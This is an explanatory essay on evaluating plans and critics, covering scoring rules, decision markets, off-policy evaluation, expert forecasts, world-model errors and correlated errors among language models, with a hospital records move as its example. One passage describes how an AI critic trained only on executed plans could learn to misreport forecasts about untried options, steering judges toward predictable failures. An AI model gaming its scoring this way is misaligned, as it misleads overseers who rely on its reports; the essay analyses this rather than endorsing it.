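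A plan might look good only because skilled users happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill $\theta$ for each user and a difficulty $\beta$ for each pairing of a question with a plan, and models the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\theta-\beta)}},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how sharply the item separates skilled users from unskilled ones. The model also takes into account how quickly users reached correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the more helpful one is the one with the lower difficulty.

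The researchers then checked how often various signals picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent following the plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models (models trained to score responses as people would) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

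None of them did better than 63%. Users weren't even good at predicting which plan would help them personally, since they did about equally well with the plan they had chosen and the one they had rejected.

Part of this failure may come from the measurement, since each plan was executed only about seven times. If one plan really works 90% of the time and the other 80%, seven runs of each would put the better plan ahead only about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a perfect judge would therefore appear to be wrong in nearly a third of such cases. The users were also choosing quickly between two plans, and nobody had asked them to find flaws. A critic who worked through each plan might have done better.

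In one trivia question, users had to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces (a New Zealand cricket team) originated. Most of them preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when a user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about something called the Super Smash. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. Users could not have found the flaw in the shorter plan by reasoning alone, because it depended on how this search tool would respond to that query.

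Another question was about notable works by the film director Andrew Stanton. Users preferred the plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that said "major films", but the search engine returned *John Carter*, a famous flop, for five of them. In a question about basketball scores, most users chose the plan that added up the season's totals before dividing by the number of games, probably because that is how people usually learn to do it. That plan led to the right answer 30% of the time, while the less familiar plan, which worked out the points per game first, always did.

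Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most of the failures, for both people and the AI agent, came from carrying out a correct step badly. A critic who checked only whether each step was correct would have approved these plans. But a plan that people tend to carry out badly is worse for them, even if all its steps are valid. A critic has to know who will carry out the plan, and with what tools, to find that kind of flaw.

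### Choices that look good one step at a time

A plan can also fail even when every step looks like the best choice at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using worlds where the effect of every action is certain and known, so neither bad luck nor missing information could cause the failures.

Choosing each step by its immediate score can provably lead to a result arbitrarily worse than the best plan. If the scoring rule ranks action A above action B, there is a possible world in which A leads to a dead end worth nothing and B leads to a reward of $M$, where $M$ can be as large as one likes. Anyone who follows the rule gets 0. Keeping several partial plans open doesn't solve the problem. If the planner keeps the ten best-scoring beginnings, there can be ten dead ends that score higher than the good beginning, and the planner drops it before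 its reward comes into view. In some of these worlds, looking one step further ahead is enough to find the best plan.

The proof covers the worst case, which a sensible scoring rule might rarely encounter. So the researchers also ran experiments in which a language model, Llama 3.1 8B by default, had to answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a network. They identified first moves that looked good but led away from the answer. A model that scored one step at a time chose these moves 56% of the time, and after its first mistake it recovered in only 5% of cases. With a short lookahead, it chose them 24% of the time and recovered in 22% of cases. When the researchers forced the right first move, all the strategies did about equally well.

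The lookahead had access to the exact result of each move, an advantage a hospital planner would not have. Explicit lookahead may also be less essential than the paper argues. In simulated household tasks, the researchers' full planning method succeeded 77.8% of the time, while a model that had learned by trial and error succeeded 77.4% of the time without running a full search during the tasks.

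These models were choosing steps, while a critic can usually read the finished plan. The results are still evidence against the common practice of giving each step to a different specialist and adding up the approvals. If the specialists only judge whether their own step looks good, nobody checks whether an early step has ruined a later one.

### Four kinds of hidden flaw in the records move

The flaws in these experiments fall into roughly four kinds, and the hospital's records move could have all of them.

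A *missing precondition* is something that a step needs and that nobody has made sure of, like the dataset that didn't exist. The night shift's shared login is another example. The new system needs every nurse to have an account, but the planners never wrote this down because they assumed it was already true. A reviewer could check this as easily as the lapsed licence, by asking one night nurse, but it is hard to think of the question. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same difficulty with incomplete descriptions.

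Then there are *steps the executor cannot do*, or cannot do well under the conditions of the plan. Suppose step 15 tells the pharmacists to compare each inpatient's drug list in the old and new systems during the switch-over weekend. With 400 inpatients and four minutes each, that is about 27 hours of work, which a few pharmacists can share. But each mismatch means a phone call to the ward, and the real average turns out to be 12 minutes, or 80 hours in total. By Sunday the pharmacists are ticking boxes without reading both lists. The step was valid, and the hospital carried it out badly, as happened in most of the Planorama failures. A critic could have tested this one in advance by timing a pharmacist on ten patients. (A pilot on one ward would test it under more realistic conditions.)

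A *clash between sound steps* is harder to find. In step 4, the records team merges duplicate records and gives each affected patient a new number. In step 9, the supplier connects the pharmacy system, which looks up allergies by the old number. The records team and the supplier would each approve their own step, but after the switch-over, patients with merged records would reach the pharmacy with no allergies listed. A critic can find this from documents alone by following one patient's number through the whole plan. But 20 steps make 190 pairs, and some clashes involve three or more steps, so following the things that many steps share, such as patient numbers, logins and the one database engineer, is probably a better use of time than checking every pair.

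The last kind is a *change in the surroundings*. In the study of research ideas, one AI proposal named models that were out of date by the time a researcher ran the experiment, but they were easy to replace. The hospital may find a change harder to deal with. Suppose a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department in month six. Admissions rise by a fifth, the wards cancel the refresher sessions in step 13 because they can't spare the staff, and the switch-over goes ahead with nurses who last saw the new system ten weeks earlier. Nobody had announced the closure when the director approved the plan, so no critic could have pointed to it. But a critic could have asked what the plan would do if admissions rose sharply before month seven, and whether anyone would have the authority to postpone the switch-over.

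## Can anyone check what would have happened under a different plan?

Suppose the hospital makes its single-weekend switch, and staff make 30 medication errors over the next month. A critic who had recommended moving one ward at a time may feel vindicated, even though staff might have made 50 errors under that plan, with half the wards on each system. In that case, the weekend switch prevented 20 errors. To find out, the director would have to see the same hospital switch both ways in the same months.

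Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome if hospital $u$ carries out plan $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome if it carries out plan $c$ instead. The effect of choosing $t$ over $c$ is

$$Y_t(u)-Y_c(u),$$

and nobody can observe both terms for the same hospital. The effect also depends on the alternative. If another year on the old system would have led to 10 errors, the weekend switch caused 20 errors relative to waiting and prevented 20 relative to the ward-by-ward move.

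Holland doesn't conclude that people can never know what causes what. Someone who flicks a light switch can be fairly sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, unless the light has been flickering all evening. It's harder to know what a year-long arithmetic programme did for one pupil, because the pupil can't repeat the year without it. Some objections to the records plan are easy to test. Two nurses can try a shared login on the new system this afternoon to see whether it will lock people out. The prediction that nurses will forget their training by month seven is harder to test, like the effect of the arithmetic programme.

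### What a critic's record leaves out

A critic's track record would help a judge decide how far to trust the critic, but when an objection stops a plan, nobody finds out whether the plan would have failed. Suppose a critic reviews 100 of a hospital's plans, 20 of which would fail. The critic objects to 40, including 15 of the bad ones, and the judge drops all 40. The hospital carries out the other 60, and 5 fail. The hospital sees the 5 failures that the critic missed, but it can't tell that 15 of the dropped plans would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

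This critic is quite good, since someone who objected to 40 plans at random would have let through 12 failures on average. But the judge can't make that comparison without knowing that 20 of the original 100 would have failed. A critic who objects to everything never lets a failure through, so a judge who counts only visible mistakes will reward critics for objecting too much.

Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence that it was right. If the critic warns about the shared login and the hospital gives every night nurse an account, nobody gets locked out. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and a director short of money may decide that the review wasn't worth its cost.

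Good outcomes are weak evidence too. Suppose half the plans that reach the director are sound, with a 90% chance of success, and half are shaky, with a 60% chance. After a success, the probability that the plan was sound rises only from 50% to 60%. A failure is stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 20%. Even a sound plan that succeeds may have been worse than one the hospital turned down.

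### Scoring the forecasts

An obvious response is to ask critics for probabilities and score them against what happens. This works well for events that the forecast can't influence, such as tomorrow's weather. Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. If the penalty is the squared difference between $p$ and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the expected penalty is

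$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster makes the first term zero by reporting $p=q$ and can't change the second. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, as here, honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score.

With plans, the forecaster can change the second term by influencing which plan the judge picks. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.1. The director carries out whichever plan has the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the director picks A and the forecaster's expected penalty is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If the forecaster reports 0.05 for A and the honest 0.1 for B, the director picks B and the expected penalty falls to $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. The hospital then carries out a plan with a 0.9 probability of failing, and nobody discovers the lie about A because A is never tried.

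Auditing the forecaster's record wouldn't reveal the lie either. Over many such decisions, the hospital would carry out some plans that the forecaster had rated at 10%, and about 10% of those would succeed, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated.

Decision markets have a similar problem. In these markets, traders forecast the result of each option, and the decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose one. Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the options not chosen. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can then distort the forecasts for those options without losing money.

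*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that uses a market's forecasts to choose between solar and wind energy. The market forecasts a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders are rewarded for improving the forecast of the chosen option. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

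Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that the problem is general. As Chen and colleagues describe the result, no scoring rule can make full honesty a forecaster's single best strategy if the decision maker chooses by a fixed rule without any randomness. Forecasters then have no reason to be accurate about options that nobody will try.

If developers trained an AI critic on scores for the plans that people carried out, training could favour forecasts that lead judges to choose predictable plans, including predictable failures, even if the critic didn't intend this.

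### Giving every plan a chance

The judge can fix this by giving every option some chance of being carried out and dividing the score by that chance. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

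Suppose the director carries out the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. The penalty for a forecast is now its squared error divided by the probability of choosing the plan that was carried out, either 0.95 or 0.05. An honest forecaster expects a total penalty of $0.25+0.09=0.34$. The forecaster who reports 0.05 for A now expects about 0.54, because the hospital sometimes carries out A, and the squared error of the false forecast is then multiplied by 20.

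The drawback is that one time in twenty the hospital knowingly carries out the worse plan, which the director expects to fail. The hospital's average chance of success falls only from 50% to 48%. The director could cut the probability of choosing the worse plan to one in a thousand, but would then wait through about a thousand decisions, on average, to see it carried out once. If forecasters realise that the director would back out when the dice picked the worse plan, the director gets no benefit from rolling them. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) makes the related point that the decision rule that is best for the judge's own welfare destroys the forecaster's incentive to be honest.

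When failures do little harm, though, this is a practical way to test critics. Suppose a critic rejects 200 small software changes a year and says that at least 70% of them would have failed. A company could try 10 of the 200, chosen at random, on a system that it can restore from a backup. If 8 or more worked, that would be strong evidence against the critic's claim, since it would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the claim were true. A hospital can't run this test on a plan that might wipe its allergy records.

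### Honest forecasts without randomising

The judge could instead ask an expert to recommend a plan and pay the expert according to how well it goes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payment schemes make an honest recommendation the expert's best strategy. Paying for an accurate forecast of the recommended plan's outcome doesn't work. If the best plan has four equally likely outcomes and a bad plan has one certain outcome, a standard accuracy score gives the expert 0.25 on average for recommending the best plan and 1 for recommending the bad one.

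The schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert with shares wants the project to go well, and the number they buy at different prices reveals how well they expect it to go. But no such scheme can also strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the expected value, such as the probability of a particular failure. This is a serious limitation for critics, because those probabilities are much of what a judge wants from them.

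Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that when there are several experts, the scheme mustn't let any of them bet against the project. A critic who was paid when a criticised plan failed would want the director to approve a bad plan, and might keep its worst flaw quiet until the plan was approved.

Another approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that a judge can always choose the plan with the best forecast if at least two forecasters play a zero-sum game, where one gains what the other loses. For each plan, the judge considers only the most favourable forecast. In the example above, if one forecaster falsely reports 0.05 for A and the other truthfully reports 0.5, the hospital carries out A, and the first expects to lose 0.2025 points to the second. Overrating B doesn't help a forecaster either, because the hospital then carries out B, which exposes the exaggeration.

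This avoids deliberately carrying out bad plans, but the rival has to know enough about A to contradict the lie. It would provide little protection if the two forecasters were copies of one model that shared a mistaken view of A, or if they colluded.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that scoring also works when the outcome doesn't depend on whether the judge follows the advice. A critic of the records plan could forecast January's admissions, or whether the supplier will finish another hospital's pharmacy link on time. The director can check either forecast even after rejecting the plan. These forecasts would build a useful record of the critic's judgement, but they wouldn't show how well the critic predicts the plan's own effects.

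Experts may also care which plan is chosen for reasons unrelated to their score, as the records supplier would. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that compensate experts for decisions that go against their interests. But according to Chen and colleagues, it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, so it doesn't solve the problem for forecasts of a plan's results.

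### Estimating an untried plan from old records

A critic may not need anyone to carry out the plan if enough people have already done similar things. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a plan would perform from records of people or machines that weren't following it. In its simplest form, it gives each record a weight. For a record with actions $a_1,\dots,a_{20}$, the weight is

$$w=\prod_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\pi(a_k)}{b(a_k)},$$

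where $\pi(a_k)$ is the probability that the plan would take that action at step $k$ and $b(a_k)$ is the probability that whoever made the record would take it. The estimate is the average of each record's outcome multiplied by its weight. Dividing by $b$ corrects for the fact that some actions are rarer in the records than others, much as the teaching assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to come up.

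Long plans make this very hard. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of 20 steps, and the people in the records chose between them with equal probability. A record matches a given plan at every step with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Ten thousand records would have about a 1% chance of including even one match. Records that don't match get a weight of zero, so even a large archive would usually provide no information about how the plan would have turned out.

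The method works much better for plans that resemble what people already do. If the people in the records chose the plan's action 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of the records would match all 20 steps, or around 1,200 in the same archive. But critics are most useful on unfamiliar plans, and the method can't evaluate a plan that includes a step nobody in the records took, however many records there are.

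If only three of the 20 choices matter, one record in eight would match a given plan on those three, even if the choices were made evenly at random. But identifying those three requires a world model. Simulated outcomes can also fill gaps in the records, but the results then depend on the simulator.

### How well experts predict interventions

When records are limited, a judge usually has to rely on experts. Researchers can check experts' predictions most directly when someone is about to run a large randomised experiment anyway.

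In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published one such experiment, a "megastudy" that compared many interventions at once in the same population. Collins (2022) describes the design in *Megastudy scepticism*. About 61,000 members of an American gym chain signed up for a programme to build exercise habits, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of 53 interventions or to a control group. For 28 days, each intervention group received a different mix of messages and small rewards. The control group averaged 1.48 gym visits a week. Twenty-four of the interventions had a statistically significant effect, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week. The best one rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout.

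Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople had predicted the effects, and all three groups overestimated them roughly tenfold. Bowen (2022) reanalysed the 90 practitioners' predictions in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. On average, they expected 2.5 extra visits a week, but the actual average was about one extra visit every six weeks. Predicting no effect for every intervention would have been far more accurate.

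Bowen found the same tendency, usually less extreme, in other studies:

| What experts predicted | Experts | Average prediction | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people, from text messages | 24 academics | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Rise in a target behaviour, from government nudges | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 points | 1.61 points |
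| Published psychology studies that would replicate | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

The gym forecasters also failed to predict which interventions would work best, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Collins notes that each forecaster saw only three interventions, so each intervention received 5 predictions from practitioners, 9 from academics and 17 from laypeople. The measured order of the interventions was also partly noise, so nobody could have predicted it well. With about a thousand people in each intervention, the experiment could reliably detect differences of around 0.32 visits or more, and even the best intervention added only 0.40.

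In the flu study, laypeople predicted better than scientists. Collins reports a correlation of 0.6 between the laypeople's predictions and the actual vaccination rates, although they didn't foresee which message would do best. Bowen calculates that the scientists predicted more than twice the actual effect, while Collins reports that they underestimated it by about a quarter. Either way, their predictions didn't correlate with the results, so there is little sign that expertise helped.

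The experts came closer in an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. Participants earned points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes, and the researchers paid or encouraged them differently in each condition. According to Collins, the experts were roughly right about nudges but underestimated the effect of incentives. Bowen found that the 213 economists overestimated psychological effects by an average of 67 points, on typical scores of around 2,000. For instance, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

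The economists had a large advantage over the gym forecasters, because the researchers had shown them the results of three conditions from the same experiment. Bowen found that drawing straight lines between those three results predicted the rest about as well as the economists did, so much of the economists' accuracy probably came from having seen them. A hospital that wants good forecasts might therefore benefit more from giving its critics a few real results from its own wards, perhaps from a pilot, than from looking for more eminent critics.

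*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, with 53,298 forecasts across 100 research projects and results for 66 of those projects. Forecasters again overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

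So a judge should probably ask several critics, average their forecasts and expect a somewhat smaller benefit than that average, without giving extra weight to whoever sounds most certain. Bowen adds that researchers tend to run experiments whose results aren't obvious, so these results may be unusually hard to predict. That could explain why the experts' predictions were noisy, but not why they were so often too optimistic.

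### When trials and precedents supply a comparison

One could object that this overstates the problem of not seeing what would have happened under a different plan. Doctors can't see how a patient would have done on a different drug either, but they have still learned which drugs work. Most plans resemble earlier ones, and organisations can compare results across many cases.

Holland describes two ways to do this. One is to assume that things stay the same. If a machine behaved one way yesterday without a treatment, and nothing else has changed, an engineer can apply the treatment today and compare. The comparison works only if the timing doesn't matter and the earlier run left no lasting effect. A company that installs a similar software update every week comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, and one that can restore a system to exactly the same state comes closer still. The hospital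 can't use this method for its records move, because the first attempt would retrain the staff and change the data.

The other way is to compare averages across many cases, ideally after assigning the cases to plans at random. This estimates the average effect over a group of hospitals instead of the effect on one hospital, which nobody can observe. The average may be a poor guide to any one of them. A plan that prevents 20 errors at each of half the hospitals and causes 20 at each of the rest has an average effect of zero.

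Without random assignment, precedents can be badly misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 hospitals that switched over a single weekend succeeded, compared with 67 of 100 that moved ward by ward. The weekend switch looks better. But 80 of the weekend hospitals were small, and 80 of the ward-by-ward hospitals were large:

| Hospitals that succeeded | Weekend switch | Ward by ward |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
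| Large | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

The ward-by-ward move did better in both groups. The weekend switch only looked better overall because small hospitals, which find any move easier, tended to choose it. A critic who knows each hospital's size can correct for this, but not for differences that nobody recorded, such as how good each hospital's project manager was.

Randomising would fix that, but a trial would need nearly 400 hospitals per plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a plan that works half the time and one that works 60% of the time. Those hospitals would also have to accept a randomly assigned plan, and the results would arrive long after this director has to decide.

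Megastudies have worked best with small, repeatable interventions. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, say that most have tested messages, online activities and small rewards for up to a month or two, and that a trial may need tens or hundreds of thousands of participants. They acknowledge that laws and policies are harder to assign at random, and that many of the most effective solutions may be impossible to test this way. Results may also not carry over to a new setting. Collins thinks that if differences in context make separate experiments hard to compare, they also make a megastudy's results less useful elsewhere.

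The director can still run trials on parts of the plan. The hospital could randomly assign half of its 1,200 nurses to classroom training and half to practice on a test system, then compare how much each group remembers two months later. That would settle one of the critic's objections, but it wouldn't show whether the whole switch-over will work, because all the wards depend on a single pharmacy link.

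## What if the reviewer's picture of the world is wrong?

Under step 16 of the hospital's records plan, nurses must enter every dose of medicine at the bedside, starting on the Monday after the switch-over. Whether they do will depend partly on how they react if the new system is slow, and the plan includes no prediction about that. The proposer expects nurses to wait for the screen, while the critic expects them to note doses on paper and type them in at the end of the shift. If each entry takes 20 seconds longer than before and a nurse gives 60 doses, waiting adds 20 minutes to a shift that was already full. But while the doses are only on paper, another nurse may open the record, see no painkiller listed at noon and give a second one.

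The proposer and the critic have different world models, and neither has written down where they differ, so they could argue for an hour without finding the disagreement. The critic says two hours of training is too little, the proposer replies that other hospitals managed with less, and the director takes this for a dispute about training.

Many disputes about plans are probably like this, because a plan's text lists actions, while its success depends on how the world responds to them. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts world models by whether the laws they must follow are physical, digital, social or scientific. The records plan depends mostly on digital and social laws. A critic who is wrong about the pharmacy link can correct the mistake by reading the software's specification, but no equivalent document describes how the nurses will behave.

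### How small errors grow

A forecast of a long plan is a chain of short forecasts, each starting from the situation the last one predicted. If a world model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere in 50 steps is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. This is the same arithmetic as for failures in a plan's own steps, applied to errors in the forecast.

*Imagine to Act* (2026) tested a model that generates the screens an AI agent would see while using software. At each of the ten steps in a run, between 78% and 85% of the generated screens passed an automatic quality check, and late steps were no worse than early ones. But only 9.3% of runs passed the check at all ten steps.

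A judge cares about how far such errors shift the plan's estimated value. The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. A simplified version is easy to derive. Let each of a plan's $H$ steps earn between 0 and 1 point, and let the model go wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. By step $k$, the chance that the forecast has gone wrong is at most $k\varepsilon$, so the forecast of that step's points is off by at most $k\varepsilon$ on average. Over the whole plan, the error is at most

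$$\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+H)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With a 1% error rate, the possible error is 0.55 points for 10 steps, 2.1 for 20 and 8.2 for 40, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that misjudging how good each situation is does less harm than mispredicting which situation will arise. In the simplified version, the error from misjudging situations grows only in proportion to $H$.

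The error can grow with the square of the horizon because every step is scored. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if only the final outcome counts, the error grows at most in proportion to the horizon. So a director who cares only whether the new system works in month nine faces a smaller possible error than one who counts medication errors every week until then.

These are worst cases, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the original limit. In practice, how much error builds up depends on whether the world amplifies or dampens it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the total error when each step multiplies the existing error by up to $L$ and adds some new error. If each step adds one unit, the total can reach about 187 units after 20 steps when $L$ is 1.2, but never exceeds 5 when $L$ is 0.8.

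In a hospital, some problems fade and others grow. A supplier's one-week delay has no lasting effect if the schedule has two weeks of slack. A backlog of unentered doses can keep growing, because nurses who are behind make more mistakes, and fixing the mistakes puts them further behind. A critic's forecast deserves less trust when the plan depends on a process like the backlog. Developers of world models limit compounding errors by making shorter forecasts and comparing several models, but no method eliminates them, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026).

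### An accurate model that planned badly

Two studies from August 2026 give a reason to doubt that the reviewer with the best record on short-range predictions is the best reviewer of a long plan. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested versions of LeWorldModel, a program that learns to predict what happens in a simple navigation task, where a dot has to reach a goal somewhere in two rooms joined by one door. A planner uses the model to predict the results of many possible moves and picks the moves that seem to end closest to the goal.

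Singh measured each version's error in predicting one step ahead, on a scale where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. Each version then tried 50 nearby goals and 50 distant ones:

| Version | One-step error | Nearby goals reached | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |
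| Random moves | n/a | 18% | 2% |

Better prediction went with better planning for nearby goals, but the version with the highest one-step error did best by a wide margin for distant ones. With a shorter time limit, the two more accurate versions finished farther from the distant goals, on average, than a dot moving at random. Singh suggested that accurate models might lead the planner to commit to extreme moves and overshoot, but didn't test this. The two more accurate versions also used three past frames, while the third used one, and this difference could have been the real cause.

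Singh's second study, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), found a better explanation in how the planner scored predicted results. The predictions themselves were good enough, since the most accurate version's were still good 75 steps ahead and the planner used only 25. To score a result, the planner took the difference between the model's internal representations of the predicted end point and the goal, and treated it as a distance. This measure rose with true distance only up to about 80 units, in an arena about 192 units across, and fell beyond about 120, so a dot far from its goal could appear to make progress by moving away. Across four versions, success on distant goals followed the quality of this measure exactly.

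Singh then replaced only the scoring rule, without retraining the model, and the most accurate version's success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. The new rule estimated how many steps apart two situations were. It predicted straight-line distance less well than another replacement rule, which raised success to 88%, but it counted extra steps for crossing the wall.

So the study doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. With a sound scoring rule, the most accurate version did better than the least accurate one, which reached 80%, although the comparison isn't quite even because the least accurate version kept its old rule. A reviewer can predict events well and still rank plans badly by measuring progress the wrong way. In the records move, a critic might correctly forecast how many records the staff will have copied by month six and treat that number as progress, even though duplicates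 among those records make allergies harder to find.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from one toy environment and four versions, each trained once. Several design choices also differed at once between the versions with good measures and those with bad ones. The new rule worked much less well on the original developers' version, raising its success rate only from 14% to 34%. That version's imagined situations had drifted too far from the real ones Singh had trained the rule on.

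### The optimiser's curse

Even a reviewer whose errors average out to zero will tend to overrate the plan they score highest, just as they would the best-scoring of ten drafts, because part of that high score is luck. Smith and Winkler named this effect and calculated its size in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, then on average the best-looking of 3 plans appears 0.85 better than it is. This overestimate rises to 1.54 for 10 plans and about 2.5 for 100.

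Plans don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for plan $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value, and let $c$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_c-\mu_c\;\ge\;V_c-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no plan is truly better than $b$, and the right one because no plan has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term is zero on average, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

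Disappointment shrinks when the plans really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three plans spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 instead of the original paper's 0.22. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share an error. If every draft of the records move uses the same supplier, a mistaken view of that supplier raises or lowers all the estimates together and doesn't favour any one draft.

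Searching among plans is still worthwhile. If the plans' true values vary as much as the reviewer's errors do, the best-looking of 100 plans appears about 3.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and about half of that difference is real.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the critic's world model leaves out tiredness. A draft that has the only database engineer work 60 hours without a break then looks fast and cheap, so it gets the top score. If one draft in 1,000 has a flaw like this, a proposer who writes 10 drafts has about a 1% chance of including one, but a proposer who writes 1,000 has about a 63% chance, and the critic will recommend the flawed draft. The proposer needn't intend to deceive, because a strong search for plans that score well also finds the critic's mistakes. Drexler's scheme, in which models write many plans and critics discard most of them,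 is vulnerable to this problem.

### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the reviewer knew beforehand. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(V-m),$$

where $m$ is the average true value of plans of this kind, $\tau$ the standard deviation of those values, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors. Suppose records moves save hospitals an average of £1 million a year, with a standard deviation of £0.5 million, and the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of £1 million. A draft that promises £3 million should then be expected to save about £1.4 million.

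If the same figures apply to every plan, the correction lowers expectations without changing which plan ranks first. It matters more when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label reading 50, and the other nine have labels that could be off by up to about 20. The highest label among the nine reads 60, but each of those boxes holds only 45 coins. Similarly, a modest plan that the hospital has estimated carefully may be a better choice than a more impressive draft with a less reliable estimate. Another commenter recommended scrutinizing whichever option looks best most closely, which seems sensible for a critic with limited time.

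It is hard to estimate $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. A hospital that has never moved its records has little evidence to use, and it can't learn how large its reviewer's errors are from plans that nobody carried out. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities should come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. A rough prior is probably still better than taking the winning estimate at face value, as long as the judge doesn't treat the corrected figure as precise.

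Ben-Haim instead proposes setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the plan that would still meet it under the largest errors. Suppose the director needs savings of at least £0.5 million. The £3 million draft can be off by 2.5 times its typical error of £1 million before it falls short. A plan with an estimate of £1.6 million and a typical error of £0.3 million can be off by almost 3.7 times that error, so it is the safer choice. This method doesn't need a prior, but the director still has to know roughly how wrong each estimate could be.

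### Critics that share the proposer's mistakes

Using a different AI model as the critic helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

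Models still tend to make the same mistakes. In an October 2026 test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026).

Some of this agreement comes from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which would attract even reasoners with nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was and found that 38 models still shared more errors across ten benchmarks than chance would predict.

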